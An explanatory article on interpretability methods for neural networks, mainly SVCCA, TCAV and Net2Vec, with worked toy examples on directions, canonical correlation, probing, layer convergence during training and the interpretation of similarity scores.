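# Directions that explain many examples at once: SVCCA, TCAV and Net2Vec

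## What is a direction in a neural network, and how does it differ from an explanation of one example?

SVCCA, Net2Vec and TCAV, published in 2017 and 2018, are methods for studying what a trained neural network has learned. They were tested mostly on image classifiers, which take in a photograph and give a score for each of many classes, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". Researchers use each method to look for directions inside the network, which are weighted combinations of its internal numbers that apply across many photographs or across two different networks. The more familiar kind of explanation marks the pixels in a single photograph that mattered most to its score.

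A network computes its scores in stages called layers, and each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the results and usually passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training sets the weights. The number a neuron outputs for one input is its activation. The input pixels and output class scores have an obvious meaning, but the activations of the layers in between come without labels.

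In a convolutional network, a kind common in image work, neurons are grouped by filter. A filter is a small detector that applies the same weights at every position in the image and produces a separate activation at each. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) picture a layer's activations as a cube, with two sides for the position in the image and the third for the filter. In GoogLeNet, the classifier they worked with, the cube covers hundreds of filters and tens of thousands of neurons.

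### Four images and two neurons

Take a layer with only two neurons and run four photographs through the network, two of striped things and two of plain ones.

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (striped) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| B (striped) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| C (plain) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| D (plain) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Neuron 1 alone can't separate striped images from plain ones, because it outputs 1 for both striped image B and plain image C. Neuron 2 alone can't either, because it outputs 1 for both striped image A and plain image C. But the sum of the two activations is 4 for each striped image and 2 for each plain one, so any threshold between 2 and 4 separates them without error.

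That sum is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of a layer's neurons or filters, written as a vector of weights, here (1, 1). The name comes from plotting the activations on a graph. Image A is a point three steps along one axis and one step along the other, and the weights (1, 1) make an arrow pointing diagonally from the origin. Multiplying each of an image's activations by its weight and adding the results measures how far the image lies along the arrow. The exact distance is this sum divided by the arrow's length, which changes only the scale.

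Neuron 1 by itself is the direction (1, 0), so single neurons are directions too. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) asked whether there is any reason to expect more meaning along a neuron's own axis than along another direction. The useful direction is easy to spot by eye in a table of two columns, but not in a real layer. They wrote that they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions", or whether especially meaningful ones even exist.

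A basis is a set of directions that can be scaled and added to give any activation vector of the layer in exactly one way. The two neuron axes form one basis for the toy layer, and the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) form another. Image A, which is (3, 1) in the neuron basis, is twice the first of these directions plus the second. In the new basis the four images are (2, 1), (2, −1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). This change loses no information, and the first number now separates striped from plain images by itself. In some layers, though, the neuron basis is special. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of current research on the internals of networks, that a function like ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes matter to the computation. Where no such function applies, those axes have no special role.

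### Rows and columns

Each row of the table describes one image by the neurons' responses to it, so image A is (3, 1). Each column describes one neuron by its responses to all the images, so neuron 1 is (3, 1, 1, 2). The layer's representation is the whole table, which contains all the layer's activations over a set of inputs.

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) represents a neuron as a column, the list of its responses over a dataset, and a layer as everything that can be built by weighting and adding its neurons' columns. The paper distinguishes this from the more usual practice of describing one input by a layer's activations, which form a row. Columns are useful for comparing two networks because they have one entry per image, so they line up as long as both networks receive the same images. Rows from two networks can't be matched entry by entry, because the networks may have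 different numbers of neurons, and the first neuron in one need not correspond to the first neuron in the other.

Suppose the second network has a neuron with the responses (4, 4, 2, 2). Its correlation is about 0.30 with neuron 1 of the table and about 0.69 with neuron 2, so comparing individual neurons would show one weak match and one moderate match. But its correlation with the sum of neurons 1 and 2 is exactly 1. These calculations don't use the labels "striped" and "plain".

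TCAV and Net2Vec start from rows and need the labels. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced TCAV in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They fit a linear classifier that separates the activations of, say, striped things from those of random photographs, and take the direction from its weights. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, learn one weight per filter from BRODEN, a collection of more than 60,000 images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to whole scenes. A probe dataset is a collection that researchers run through a finished network to study it, and a concept vector is any direction fitted to examples of a labelled concept.

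The toy table makes a separating direction look more reliable than it is. With hundreds of neurons and only a few dozen images, some set of weights will separate almost any two groups of images, even groups chosen at random. Kim and colleagues warn that even a meaningless set of images yields a vector. A separating direction is therefore weak evidence until it also works on images that were not used to fit it.

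### The heatmap of one image

Per-example attribution is the general name for explanations that score the parts of one input by their effect on one output. For images the result is usually a heatmap, or saliency map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reached theirs by way of a classifier that hardly needs explaining, one whose class score is a plain weighted sum of the pixels:

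S(I) = w · I + b

Here I is the image as a list of pixel values, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The size of a pixel's weight measures that pixel's importance, which is the same for every image. A deep network's score is nonlinear, but a weighted sum approximates it near any given photograph, much as a tangent approximates a curve. The weights of this approximation are the derivatives of the class score with respect to each pixel, taken at that photograph, and one backward pass through the network computes them all. The heatmap shows their absolute values, using the largest value across the colour channels for each pixel.

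The map therefore shows only which pixels in this photograph need the least change to move the class score the most. Those pixels can differ in another photograph. Suppose the score is the product of two pixel values, p and q. In a photograph where p is 5 and q is 2, the derivative is 2 for p and 5 for q, so the map highlights q. Where p is 2 and q is 5, it highlights p. Both maps are correct, but neither shows which pixel matters to the class in general.

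Within that limit, the maps help locate objects. Simonyan and colleagues used a standard colour segmentation routine to turn them into boxes around objects, and entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their error was 46.4 percent, against 29.9 percent for the winner, but their network's training labels never included an object's location. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches the same gradient, and describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at". That description goes beyond the mathematics, because the gradient only measures how small changes to a pixel affect the score. A pixel can contribute a lot to the score even when changing it slightly barely affects the score.

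The person looking at such maps has to work out what they show about a class. Kim and colleagues give the example of two cat pictures, where the ears are brighter in one heatmap than in the other. To judge how important ears are to the class "cat", one would have to go through many pictures and form an impression.

### Groups for one image, directions for many

Olah and colleagues criticised heatmaps for two further reasons. A pixel's meaning depends on its neighbours and changes with brightness or contrast, and the usual map covers only one class at a time. They attributed class scores to neurons in the hidden layers instead of to pixels. They estimated a neuron's effect on a class score by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the score rises with that activation. This let them check whether a filter for floppy ears had contributed to the label "Labrador retriever", whereas a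 pixel map could only highlight the region of the ear.

Olah and colleagues then had too many filters and positions to show anybody, so they used non-negative matrix factorization to group them. They flattened the cube of activations for one photograph into a table with a row for each position and a column for each filter. The factorization approximates this table with a small number of groups. Each group has a map of where in the image it is active and a list of how much each filter contributes, and every number in both is zero or positive. This restriction suits a layer with ReLU, whose activations are never negative, and in the researchers' experience it gave groups that seemed more independent and easier to recognise.

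Each of these groups is a weighted combination of filters, so it is also a direction, fitted to the positions in a single photograph. In a picture of a Labrador on a lawn, filters for fur and for ears may well be active together and end up in one group, but a picture of a fur coat gives no reason to group them. Olah and colleagues say that "each image requires calculating a unique set of groups". An explanation built from directions can therefore still be an explanation of one example, depending on how many inputs the directions had to fit.

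In the same article they contrast their groups with recent work on "globally" meaningful directions, which they thought would help people understand several examples at once or compare models. They cite SVCCA, Net2Vec and TCAV. A year later, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) called the restriction to a single input a major weakness of such displays. It took a different approach from the work on directions, collecting activations from one million images and averaging those that lay close together.

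The three methods answer different questions. SVCCA finds combinations of neurons in one layer that respond to a set of inputs in the same way as combinations in another layer, which may belong to a second network or to the same network earlier in its training. Net2Vec finds the weighting of filters that best picks out a given concept, and tests whether a single filter would do as well and whether that filter also serves other concepts. TCAV relates a concept to a class. For example, it measures the share of zebra photographs whose zebra score would rise if their activations moved slightly along the direction for stripes.

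### Encoded and used

A layer encodes a concept if the concept can be read from its activations. The network uses the concept if changing it in that layer changes the output. In the toy table, the layer encodes stripes because they can be read from the sum of the two neurons. If the next layer computes its zebra score as neuron 1 minus neuron 2, image A scores 2. Moving image A's activations along the stripe direction, from (3, 1) to (4, 2), leaves the score at 2, so the zebra score doesn't use the stripes. If the score were the sum of the two neurons instead, the same change would raise it from 4 to 6.

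Real networks can encode information that doesn't help with their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. They then fitted a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations, to tell the tense of new sentences. The probe was right 78 to 83 percent of the time for these networks and 80 to 83 percent for networks trained on mixed tenses. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the networks started with random vectors instead, the probe was right only 60 to 63 percent of the time.

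Removing a concept from a network's activations can test whether the network uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of the language model BERT and measured the effect on its word predictions. In the simplest case, removal means subtracting from each activation vector its component along the probe's direction. In the toy table, this turns striped image A and plain image D into the same vector, (1, −1), so no later layer could tell them apart. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe reads a property and how much the task depends on it. Barez and colleagues note that an unchanged output after removal is harder to interpret, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

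Even when a network uses a concept, the fitting procedure can pick the wrong direction for it. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fitted directions for a person's birth year in the language model Llama-2-7B. To test a direction, they replaced the component along it for somebody born in, for example, the 1920s with the value for somebody born in the 1980s, and checked whether the predicted decade changed to match.

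| Direction | Error in reading the year | Error after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Least squares with a penalty on large weights | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Trained directly on the result of the swap | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The direction that best predicts the target is the worst for controlling it. A swap along it gives an error of 13.7, the same as making no swap. Emneby and colleagues trace this to how ordinary least squares sets its weights. Along each of the layer's principal directions (uncorrelated directions, ordered by how much the activations vary), the weight is the covariance with the target divided by the variance. A direction with a covariance of 1 and a variance of 4 gets a weight of 0.25, while one that hardly varies, with a chance covariance of 0.0001 and a variance of 0.0001, gets a weight of 1, so noise can outweigh signal. Some of the predictive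 accuracy on Llama is surely overfitting, since the probe had 4,096 weights and its error was measured on the same 8,000 prompts used to fit them. But overfitting doesn't fully explain the result, because the pattern was the same in a small network where they could enumerate every possible input up to a given length. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a milder case in the model Qwen3 14B, where one can often read which parent category a concept belongs to, but the directions found have only weak control over the words the model predicts.

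Net2Vec's weights and SVCCA's correlations are evidence about what a network encodes. TCAV is harder to classify because its score comes from the derivative of a class output, which depends on what the rest of the network does with the activations. But TCAV takes that derivative along a direction obtained from a classifier fitted to tell two sets of images apart, so Barez and colleagues count concept activation vectors among the methods that generally give no causal evidence about a concept's role. A positive derivative shows that the output responds to movement along the vector. To conclude that the network uses stripes, one also has to show that this movement changes how the network represents stripes and little else.

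## How does SVCCA find the directions two networks share, and what did it show?

In singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), Raghu and colleagues first record how every neuron in two layers responds to the same inputs. They then drop the directions along which a layer hardly varies, find the combinations of neurons in the two layers that correlate most strongly, and average those correlations into one score.

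### The algorithm

Let X be the first layer's table of activations, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron, and let Y be the second layer's table for the same images. SVCCA subtracts each column's mean so that every neuron averages zero over the images.

A singular value decomposition then gives each layer a new basis, made up of its principal directions, which are uncorrelated and run from the most variation to the least. Each direction has a singular value, λ, which is proportional to the standard deviation of the activations along it. SVCCA keeps the first k directions, where p is the number of neurons and k is the smallest number for which

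λ₁ + … + λₖ ≥ 0.99 × (λ₁ + … + λₚ)

In their main text, Raghu and colleagues describe this as keeping 99 percent of the variance. But variance is proportional to the square of the singular values, and the formula in their appendix adds up the unsquared values. For example, a layer might have one strong direction with a singular value of 10 and ten weak ones with singular values of 0.3. The squares add up to 100.9, of which the strong direction supplies 99.1 percent, so a variance rule would keep only that direction. The unsquared values add up to 13, of which it supplies only 77 percent, so the appendix's rule keeps all eleven directions. Anyone who programs the method from the main text alone will drop more directions than the appendix's rule does.

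The next step works on the directions that are left, so from here on X and Y have one column for each of those. Choose a vector of weights a for the first layer and b for the second, and correlate the two weighted sums:

ρ = aᵀ Σxy b / ( √(aᵀ Σxx a) × √(bᵀ Σyy b) )

Here Σxx and Σyy contain the covariances within each layer, and Σxy contains the covariances between the two layers. The first canonical correlation, ρ₁, is the highest value any choice of a and b can reach. The next, ρ₂, is the highest value for combinations that are uncorrelated with the first pair. There are as many canonical correlations as there are directions in the smaller layer.

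This doesn't require trial and error. As Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, write it, the canonical correlations are the singular values of a single matrix:

M = Σxx^(−1/2) Σxy Σyy^(−1/2)

The factors on either side of Σxy rescale each layer until it varies equally in every direction, which leaves only the relation between the layers. The SVCCA similarity is the plain average of the correlations, where c is the number of directions in the smaller layer:

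ρ̄ = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_c) / c

### Two neurons rotated

Suppose the first network has two neurons, x and y, that are uncorrelated and vary equally. The second network's two neurons output x + y and x − y. Four images are enough to show the effect.

| Image | x | y | x + y | x − y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

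The covariance of x and x + y is 1, and their variances are 1 and 2, so their correlation is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The other three pairs of neurons across the two networks have correlations of the same magnitude, though the one between y and x − y is negative. Someone comparing neurons one at a time would conclude that the networks had learned related but different things.

But the sum of the first network's neurons equals the second network's first neuron, and their difference equals its other neuron. These two combinations are uncorrelated with each other, so both canonical correlations are 1. The formula gives the same answer. The rescaled matrix M has the rows (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which have length 1 and are perpendicular, so M only rotates or reflects and its singular values are both 1.

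Rotating a layer's activations or rescaling its neurons doesn't change the canonical correlations. This suits neural networks, since the next layer could undo either change by adjusting its own weights. But the earlier step, which keeps only the directions where the activations vary most, depends on scale, because multiplying one neuron's output by a hundred changes which directions look large. Raghu and colleagues found that batch normalisation layers, which mainly shift and rescale the previous layer's outputs, scored slightly below a perfect match with that layer, because the rescaling had changed which directions were kept.

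The cut is needed because the correlations alone can't distinguish a layer with extra noise from one with extra information. Raghu and colleagues imagine a layer A with 50 directions and two layers, B and C, with 200 each. In both B and C, 50 directions match A perfectly. B's other 150 are noise, while C's other 150 contain useful information that A lacks. Since A has only 50 directions to pair off, comparing it with either layer gives 50 correlations of 1, and so an average of 1. The two comparisons differ only in the number of directions left after the cut, which drops to 50 for B, if the noise is faint, and stays at 200 for C. The averaged score doesn't include that number, so it means little unless the number of directions kept in each layer is reported with it. The cut also removes directions based only on their size, so it would keep strong noise and throw out a faint direction that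 the network needs.

### Filters and positions

In a convolutional layer, each filter produces a map of activations, and there are two ways to turn these maps into columns. To compare a layer with another version of itself, Raghu and colleagues treat each filter as one neuron and each position in each image as a separate observation. A layer with 64 filters and 16-by-16 maps then has 64 columns, each with 256 entries per image. This works because each position corresponds to the same patch of the image in both versions.

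Two different layers have no such correspondence, since a unit in one may respond to a much larger patch of the image than a unit in the other. To compare them, SVCCA treats every position of every filter as its own neuron. The same layer then has 16,384 columns with one entry per image, which makes the matrices very slow to process.

SVCCA shortens the calculation by applying a discrete Fourier transform to each filter's map, which rewrites the map as a sum of waves. The transform amounts to a rotation, so it doesn't change the canonical correlations. If the dataset contains every shifted copy of every image, waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated, and the large covariance matrix splits into small blocks, one for each frequency. In the example, 256 blocks of 64 by 64 replace a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns, which reduces the computation by a factor of about 4,000 according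 to the paper's rough formulas.

The proof also requires images that wrap around at the edges. Photographs don't wrap around, and most datasets don't contain every shifted copy of each image, so in practice the result is an approximation. Raghu and colleagues checked one filter of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that its covariances were close to the predicted pattern even without the shifted copies.

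### Twenty-five directions and 512 neurons

Raghu and colleagues first demonstrated the method on two small networks, which they trained from different random starting weights to compute four simple functions of one number. The most active neurons in the two networks traced different curves, but the curves for the top SVCCA directions nearly matched, apart from their sign. Thirty of these directions were enough to closely reproduce the output of a 200-neuron layer.

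Most of their other experiments use CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained the same convolutional network twice and applied SVCCA to matching layers, including one with 512 neurons. They then projected that layer's activations onto the top k shared directions, discarded the rest, and passed the result to the later layers without retraining. With only 25 directions, the network classified nearly as accurately as with all 512 neurons.

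For comparison, SVCCA also tested keeping k single neurons in place of k directions, choosing either random neurons or the most active ones. Both choices needed far more than 25 neurons to reach the same accuracy. These baselines are easy to beat, because a direction can draw on all 512 neurons, while a set of 25 neurons loses anything that only the other 487 contained. A harder baseline would be the 25 directions along which the one network's activity varies most, found without using a second network. If those did equally well, the experiment would show only that the layer's useful activity fits into a few dimensions, and would be little evidence about what networks share.

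A compression experiment in the same paper gives some reason for this doubt. Raghu and colleagues shrank the last five layers before the output, one after another, to 0.35 of their original size with hardly any loss of accuracy. Directions found using the network's own class scores worked better than those found using a second network trained from different starting weights. A direction's relation to the output therefore seems to have been a better guide to its usefulness than its presence in another network. A year later, Morcos and colleagues accepted that the shared directions are sufficient for the task, but wrote that the properties that make them special "remain unknown".

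Raghu and colleagues also tested whether each shared direction corresponds to a single neuron. They projected a fully connected layer onto its top 20 directions, then projected the result onto the 100 neurons most important to those directions. Accuracy was lower than with the 20 directions alone. They infer from this that each direction is spread over five or more neurons on average.

If 20 directions together require more than 100 neurons, they must use more than five each on average, and sharing neurons only raises that average. But the total would also exceed 100 if 19 directions used one neuron each and one used 82.

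How many neurons a direction needs depends on what counts as needing one. In a trained layer, nearly every direction gives nearly every neuron some weight, however tiny. If any weight counts, each direction needs almost the whole layer, and no experiment was necessary to show it. If only the neurons that matter count, the 100 would have to be the best possible choice, and a different 100 might have kept more of the accuracy. The test can also miss directions that are spread across neurons. In the rotated example, x + y and x − y each use both neurons, but keeping two neurons preserves both directions perfectly, so nothing would be lost. The experiment supports only the weaker statement with which the paper introduces it, that at least some of the directions are distributed across many neurons.

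### Fire engines, dogs and a different architecture

SVCCA can also compare a layer with a single column, such as the score for one class. This comparison is an ordinary regression, and its only canonical correlation is the correlation between the class score and the best linear prediction of that score from the layer's neurons.

Raghu and colleagues used the Fourier version of this comparison on a residual network (one with skip connections, which add a block's input to its output) trained on ImageNet. They chose five classes: fire engine and two pairs of dog breeds picked because they look alike (two terriers, and the husky and Eskimo dog). The correlation for fire engine rose at much earlier layers than the correlations for the dogs, and the curves for the two breeds in each pair nearly coincided. The similarity within pairs is a reasonable check that the method tracks something about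 the classes, though on very few of them.

The SVCCA paper suggests that fire engines are easier for the network to learn. But its curves follow depth in a finished network, not time during training. They show that fairly early layers already encode much of what predicts the fire engine score, perhaps something as simple as colour. The network could still take a long time to learn a class that is predictable from an early layer.

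On CIFAR-10, Raghu and colleagues compared a residual network with a plain convolutional one. The two networks' lower layers were noticeably similar, and the similarity declined towards the top. But in two copies of the same convolutional network with different starting weights, the first and last layers were alike and the middle ones differed. These comparisons don't show how much similarity to expect between layers that have learned nothing in common.

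### Which layers settle first

Raghu and colleagues compared each layer at many points during training with all the layers of the finished network. In both a convolutional and a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, layers near the input reached their final representation before layers farther from it, "with the exception of the very top layers". The researchers found a similar order in an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time.

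The measurement complicates this in two ways. A lower layer is closer to the input, which never changes, so some of its similarity to its final state may predate training. The unweighted average also gives equal weight to directions the network may not need. Morcos and colleagues found that many of the correlations with the final state were still changing well after performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that settled earliest stayed stable for the rest of training, while the 100 least settled soon bore no relation to their earlier versions. Lower layers still settled first in their LSTMs when the average gave more weight to directions that accounted for more of the layer's activity. In the deepest of these models, the unweighted average gave a noticeably different result.

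Later researchers used other measures and also found that shallower layers settle before deeper ones. *Subspace Clustering Based Analysis of Neural Networks* (2021) reports this order for image networks. In its experiments, the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, dropped to a fifth of its value every 30 passes through the data. Each drop made the representations jump, with larger jumps in deeper layers. When a deep layer settles therefore depends partly on when the researcher lowers the learning rate. *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) found the same order using mutual information, which can also detect nonlinear relations.

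The best evidence outside image networks comes from Pythia, a family of language models released with checkpoints saved throughout training. *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) compared each layer's activations during training with its activations at the last checkpoint. It used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely the similarities between pairs of inputs in one set of activations match those in another. In all five models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, earlier layers settled faster than later ones.

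Model size made a large difference to the rest of the network. After a fifth of training, the average similarity in the largest model was 0.8 for one type of layer component and 0.7 for the other, against about 0.5 in the two smallest. Nearly all the large model's layers already resembled their final state, so its lower layers were ahead of the others by much less. Diehl Martinez and colleagues caution that they tested only one family of models on one dataset, and that their largest model is small by current standards.

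*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) applies a stricter measure to the same family of models. It describes each layer by a dictionary of components and compares these dictionaries across checkpoints. In the three smallest Pythia models, only the first two layers reached a stable dictionary before training ended. All the others were still changing, and the later the layer, the less similar its next-to-last checkpoint was to its last. Diehl Martinez and colleagues found the same order across layers, but by their measure most layers of a small model do stabilize.

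*Which Layer is Learning Faster?* attributes this order to the shape of the error surface. Shallower layers end up in flatter minima, where the error changes less around the solution, so their gradients are steadier from step to step and they train faster. The paper also finds that shallower layers tend to learn the smoother, low-frequency parts of the target function, while deeper layers usually learn its finer detail.

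The layers improve at the same moments rather than taking turns, even if the lower ones are closer to their final state. In *LCA*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) split every drop in the training error among the individual weights, crediting each weight with its movement multiplied by the gradient. They then found the iterations at which each layer contributed most. In a three-layer network for recognising digits, all three layers peaked on the same iteration 9.4 times on average. When the researchers shifted the layers' records at random by up to two iterations, the average fell to 0.4.

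*Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) uses the same accounting to examine Raghu and colleagues' claim. Higher layers generally contributed more than lower ones at every stage of training, which the paper takes as evidence that the higher layers continue to evolve. This is rather weak support, because a layer can contribute more throughout training without being the last to settle.

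*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) challenges the bottom-up picture more directly. Billa trained six small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on eight tasks such as sorting and addition. Billa measured effective dimensionality, which is 10 for a layer with ten equally strong directions and close to 1 for a layer dominated by a single direction. It dropped sharply within the first 1,000 training steps and later recovered. The drop was largest in the layers nearest the output in all 32 combinations of task and model checked for this pattern. Billa considers this inconsistent with the assumption that features build up from simple ones in the lower layers to complex ones above. The result conflicts less with the narrower finding about settling, because a layer near the output can change the most at the start of training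 and still be the last to reach its final state.

### Freezing layers early

If lower layers finish first, they should not need further training. In what Raghu and colleagues call freeze training, each layer stops updating at a point in training proportional to its depth, so the third of ten layers would stop after 30 percent of the training time. In residual networks, whole blocks stop together. Freezing layers saves computation because the training signal no longer has to travel back through them. On CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs, both a convolutional and a residual network also generalised better with freeze training than with ordinary training.

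Brock, Lim and colleagues (2017), in *FreezeOut*, tested a similar idea in the same month and had mixed results. Their method gradually lowers each layer's learning rate to zero, starting with the first layer. It saved about 20 percent of the training time in residual networks without any loss of accuracy. In DenseNets, where each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones, a similar saving raised the test error by up to 3 percent in relative terms. In VGG, a deep network without skip connections, freezing brought no improvement. Brock and colleagues suspect that skip connections are important for freezing to work. That doesn't fit well with the gain Raghu and colleagues report for their plain convolutional network, although the VGG experiments were few and used only one schedule. *Layer Freezing & Data Sieving* (2022) still uses the idea, freezing blocks from the front of the network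 to reduce the computation needed to train sparse networks, again on the grounds that the front layers converge faster.

Freezing a layer without hurting performance is poor evidence that the layer had finished learning. Lan and colleagues froze the first layer of a residual network at its random starting weights, and performance did not suffer. When they froze the last layer this way, both training and test error improved over ten runs. The other layers evidently compensated for the random one.

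Conversely, a layer that is close to its final state can still need its last adjustments. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, trained only the first 11 layers of a 34-layer network on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. They then froze some or all of these layers and trained the rest of the network. The accuracies below are for ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks.

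| Layers frozen | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| All of the first 11 | 75.6% |
| The first 9 | 77.4% |
| The first 7 | 80.1% |
| The first 5 | 82.0% |
| The first 3 | 82.2% |
| None | 83.0% |

The weights of the 11 layers trained alone had an average correlation of 0.96 with the weights they reached when the whole network trained together. The small remaining difference accounted for more than seven percentage points of accuracy. Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation is that without the higher layers, the lower layers overfit to complicated patterns they are not suited to. Once the higher layers learn those patterns, the lower layers can return to simpler features and improve.

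This result is a reason for caution when reading the training curves. A layer whose similarity to its final state has reached 0.96 looks finished on a plot, but the last few hundredths may still matter a good deal to the network's accuracy. The setup differs from freeze training, in which the lower layers train alongside the higher ones until they are frozen, and a correlation between weights is not the same as an SVCCA score.

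## When does a high similarity score mean that two networks learned the same thing?

An SVCCA similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated layers would score. Unrelated layers score well above zero by chance, and this chance score rises with the number of neurons and falls with the number of images. Similarity measures also vary in which differences between layers they ignore, so two measures can disagree sharply about the same pair of networks.

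### Two layers of random numbers

If we run two images through two networks and plot the outputs of one neuron from each against each other, we get two points. Two points always lie on a straight line, so the neurons' correlation is 1 or −1 whatever they respond to, unless one of them gives the same output for both images. Chance correlations become small only with many more images.

Suppose both layers have 100 neurons and every activation is an independent random draw from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Each neuron's column has n entries, one per image. Subtracting the mean makes the entries add to zero, so only n − 1 can vary freely, and the column is an arrow in a space of n − 1 dimensions. The second layer's 100 columns and their weighted sums take up 100 of those dimensions.

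A random arrow has no preferred direction, so on average its squared length is spread evenly over the n − 1 dimensions. The share that falls within the second layer's 100 dimensions is therefore 100/(n − 1). This share is also the squared correlation between the arrow and the best combination of the second layer's neurons. Averaging over 100 uncorrelated directions of the first layer gives the mean squared canonical correlation:

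mean of ρ² ≈ p / (n − 1)

Here p is the number of neurons, or the number in the larger layer if the sizes differ. With p = 100 and 1,000 images, the result is 100/999, or about 0.10. With 200 images, it is 100/199, or about 0.50. With 101 images or fewer, the second layer's columns fill the whole space and every canonical correlation is 1.

SVCCA averages the correlations without squaring them, which gives higher values. For large random layers of these proportions, the average is about 0.27 with 1,000 images and 0.64 with 200. The best pair of directions has an even higher correlation, about 0.6 with 1,000 images and exactly 1 with 200. It reaches 1 because two sets of 100 dimensions within a 199-dimensional space must share at least one direction. A close match between the top directions of two networks is therefore poor evidence that they learned the same thing unless there are many more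 images than neurons.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that canonical correlation shares this problem with every measure that ignores invertible linear maps, which remix a layer's neurons into new weighted sums in a way that can be undone. Images A and B in the earlier table have the activations (3, 1) and (1, 3). A second network might give them (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its first neuron equals (3 × neuron 1 − neuron 2) / 8, and its second equals (3 × neuron 2 − neuron 1) / 8, where neurons 1 and 2 belong to the first network. With two neurons and two images, such formulas exist for almost any pair of networks. They also exist whenever each layer has at least as many neurons as there are images, provided that no image's activations are a weighted sum of the others'. A measure that ignores remixing must then give all such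 layers the same score, whatever they have learned.

Convolutional layers easily reach this limit. The layer described earlier has 16,384 neurons if every position counts separately, while the CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images. Even with the 50,000 training images, the chance level would be 0.33 before SVCCA drops any directions.

### Which differences to ignore

Raghu and colleagues wanted a measure that ignores remixing because the next layer's weights could undo it. Kornblith and colleagues agree that remixing needn't change a network's output, but object that it changes how the network trains. In the simplest networks, training progresses fastest along the directions in which the input varies most, so scale affects what a network learns. Training from different starting weights also produces similar high-variance directions, so scale is part of what networks have in common. A measure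 that ignores scale gives the same score whether two networks agree only in their strongest directions or only in their weakest.

Kornblith and colleagues want a similarity measure to ignore rotation and rescaling of the whole layer, but not rescaling of individual neurons. A measure that ignored both rotation and the rescaling of individual neurons would ignore every invertible linear change, because every such change consists of a rotation or reflection, a rescaling along the axes, and another rotation or reflection.

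| Measure | Ignores rotation | Ignores rescaling the whole layer | Ignores any invertible linear map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain canonical correlation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SVCCA | Yes | Yes | Only if the cut keeps the same directions |
| Projection-weighted CCA | No | Yes | No |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No |

The similarity measure determines what "the same" means. Two layers are the same by canonical correlation if a linear map can compute each from the other. They are the same by CKA if the distances between the images' activations match, up to one overall scale. Canonical correlation is the more natural test of what a later layer could read from the activations, and CKA is the more natural test of which images have similar activations in each network.

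### Weighting the correlations

Morcos and colleagues kept the canonical correlations but replaced SVCCA's plain average. Their projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's activity:

similarity = α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + … + α_cρ_c, with αᵢ proportional to Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, zⱼ⟩|

Here hᵢ is the list of the first layer's values along its i-th canonical direction, scaled to length 1, and zⱼ is the list of responses from neuron j in that layer. The brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The weights α sum to 1. Suppose one direction has a correlation of 1 and a weight of 0.9, and another has a correlation of 0.2 and a weight of 0.1. The weighted score is 0.92, while a plain average would be 0.6.

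To test the weighting, Morcos and colleagues built pairs of artificial layers with 200 neurons and 2,000 data points. Some dimensions were common to both layers and the rest were noise. As the share of noise grew, the plain average increasingly underestimated what the layers shared, while the weighted score held fairly steady and SVCCA fell in between. But they made the noise weaker than the signal, which favours any method that relies on strong directions. The weights also come from only one of the two layers, so the score can change if the layers are swapped.

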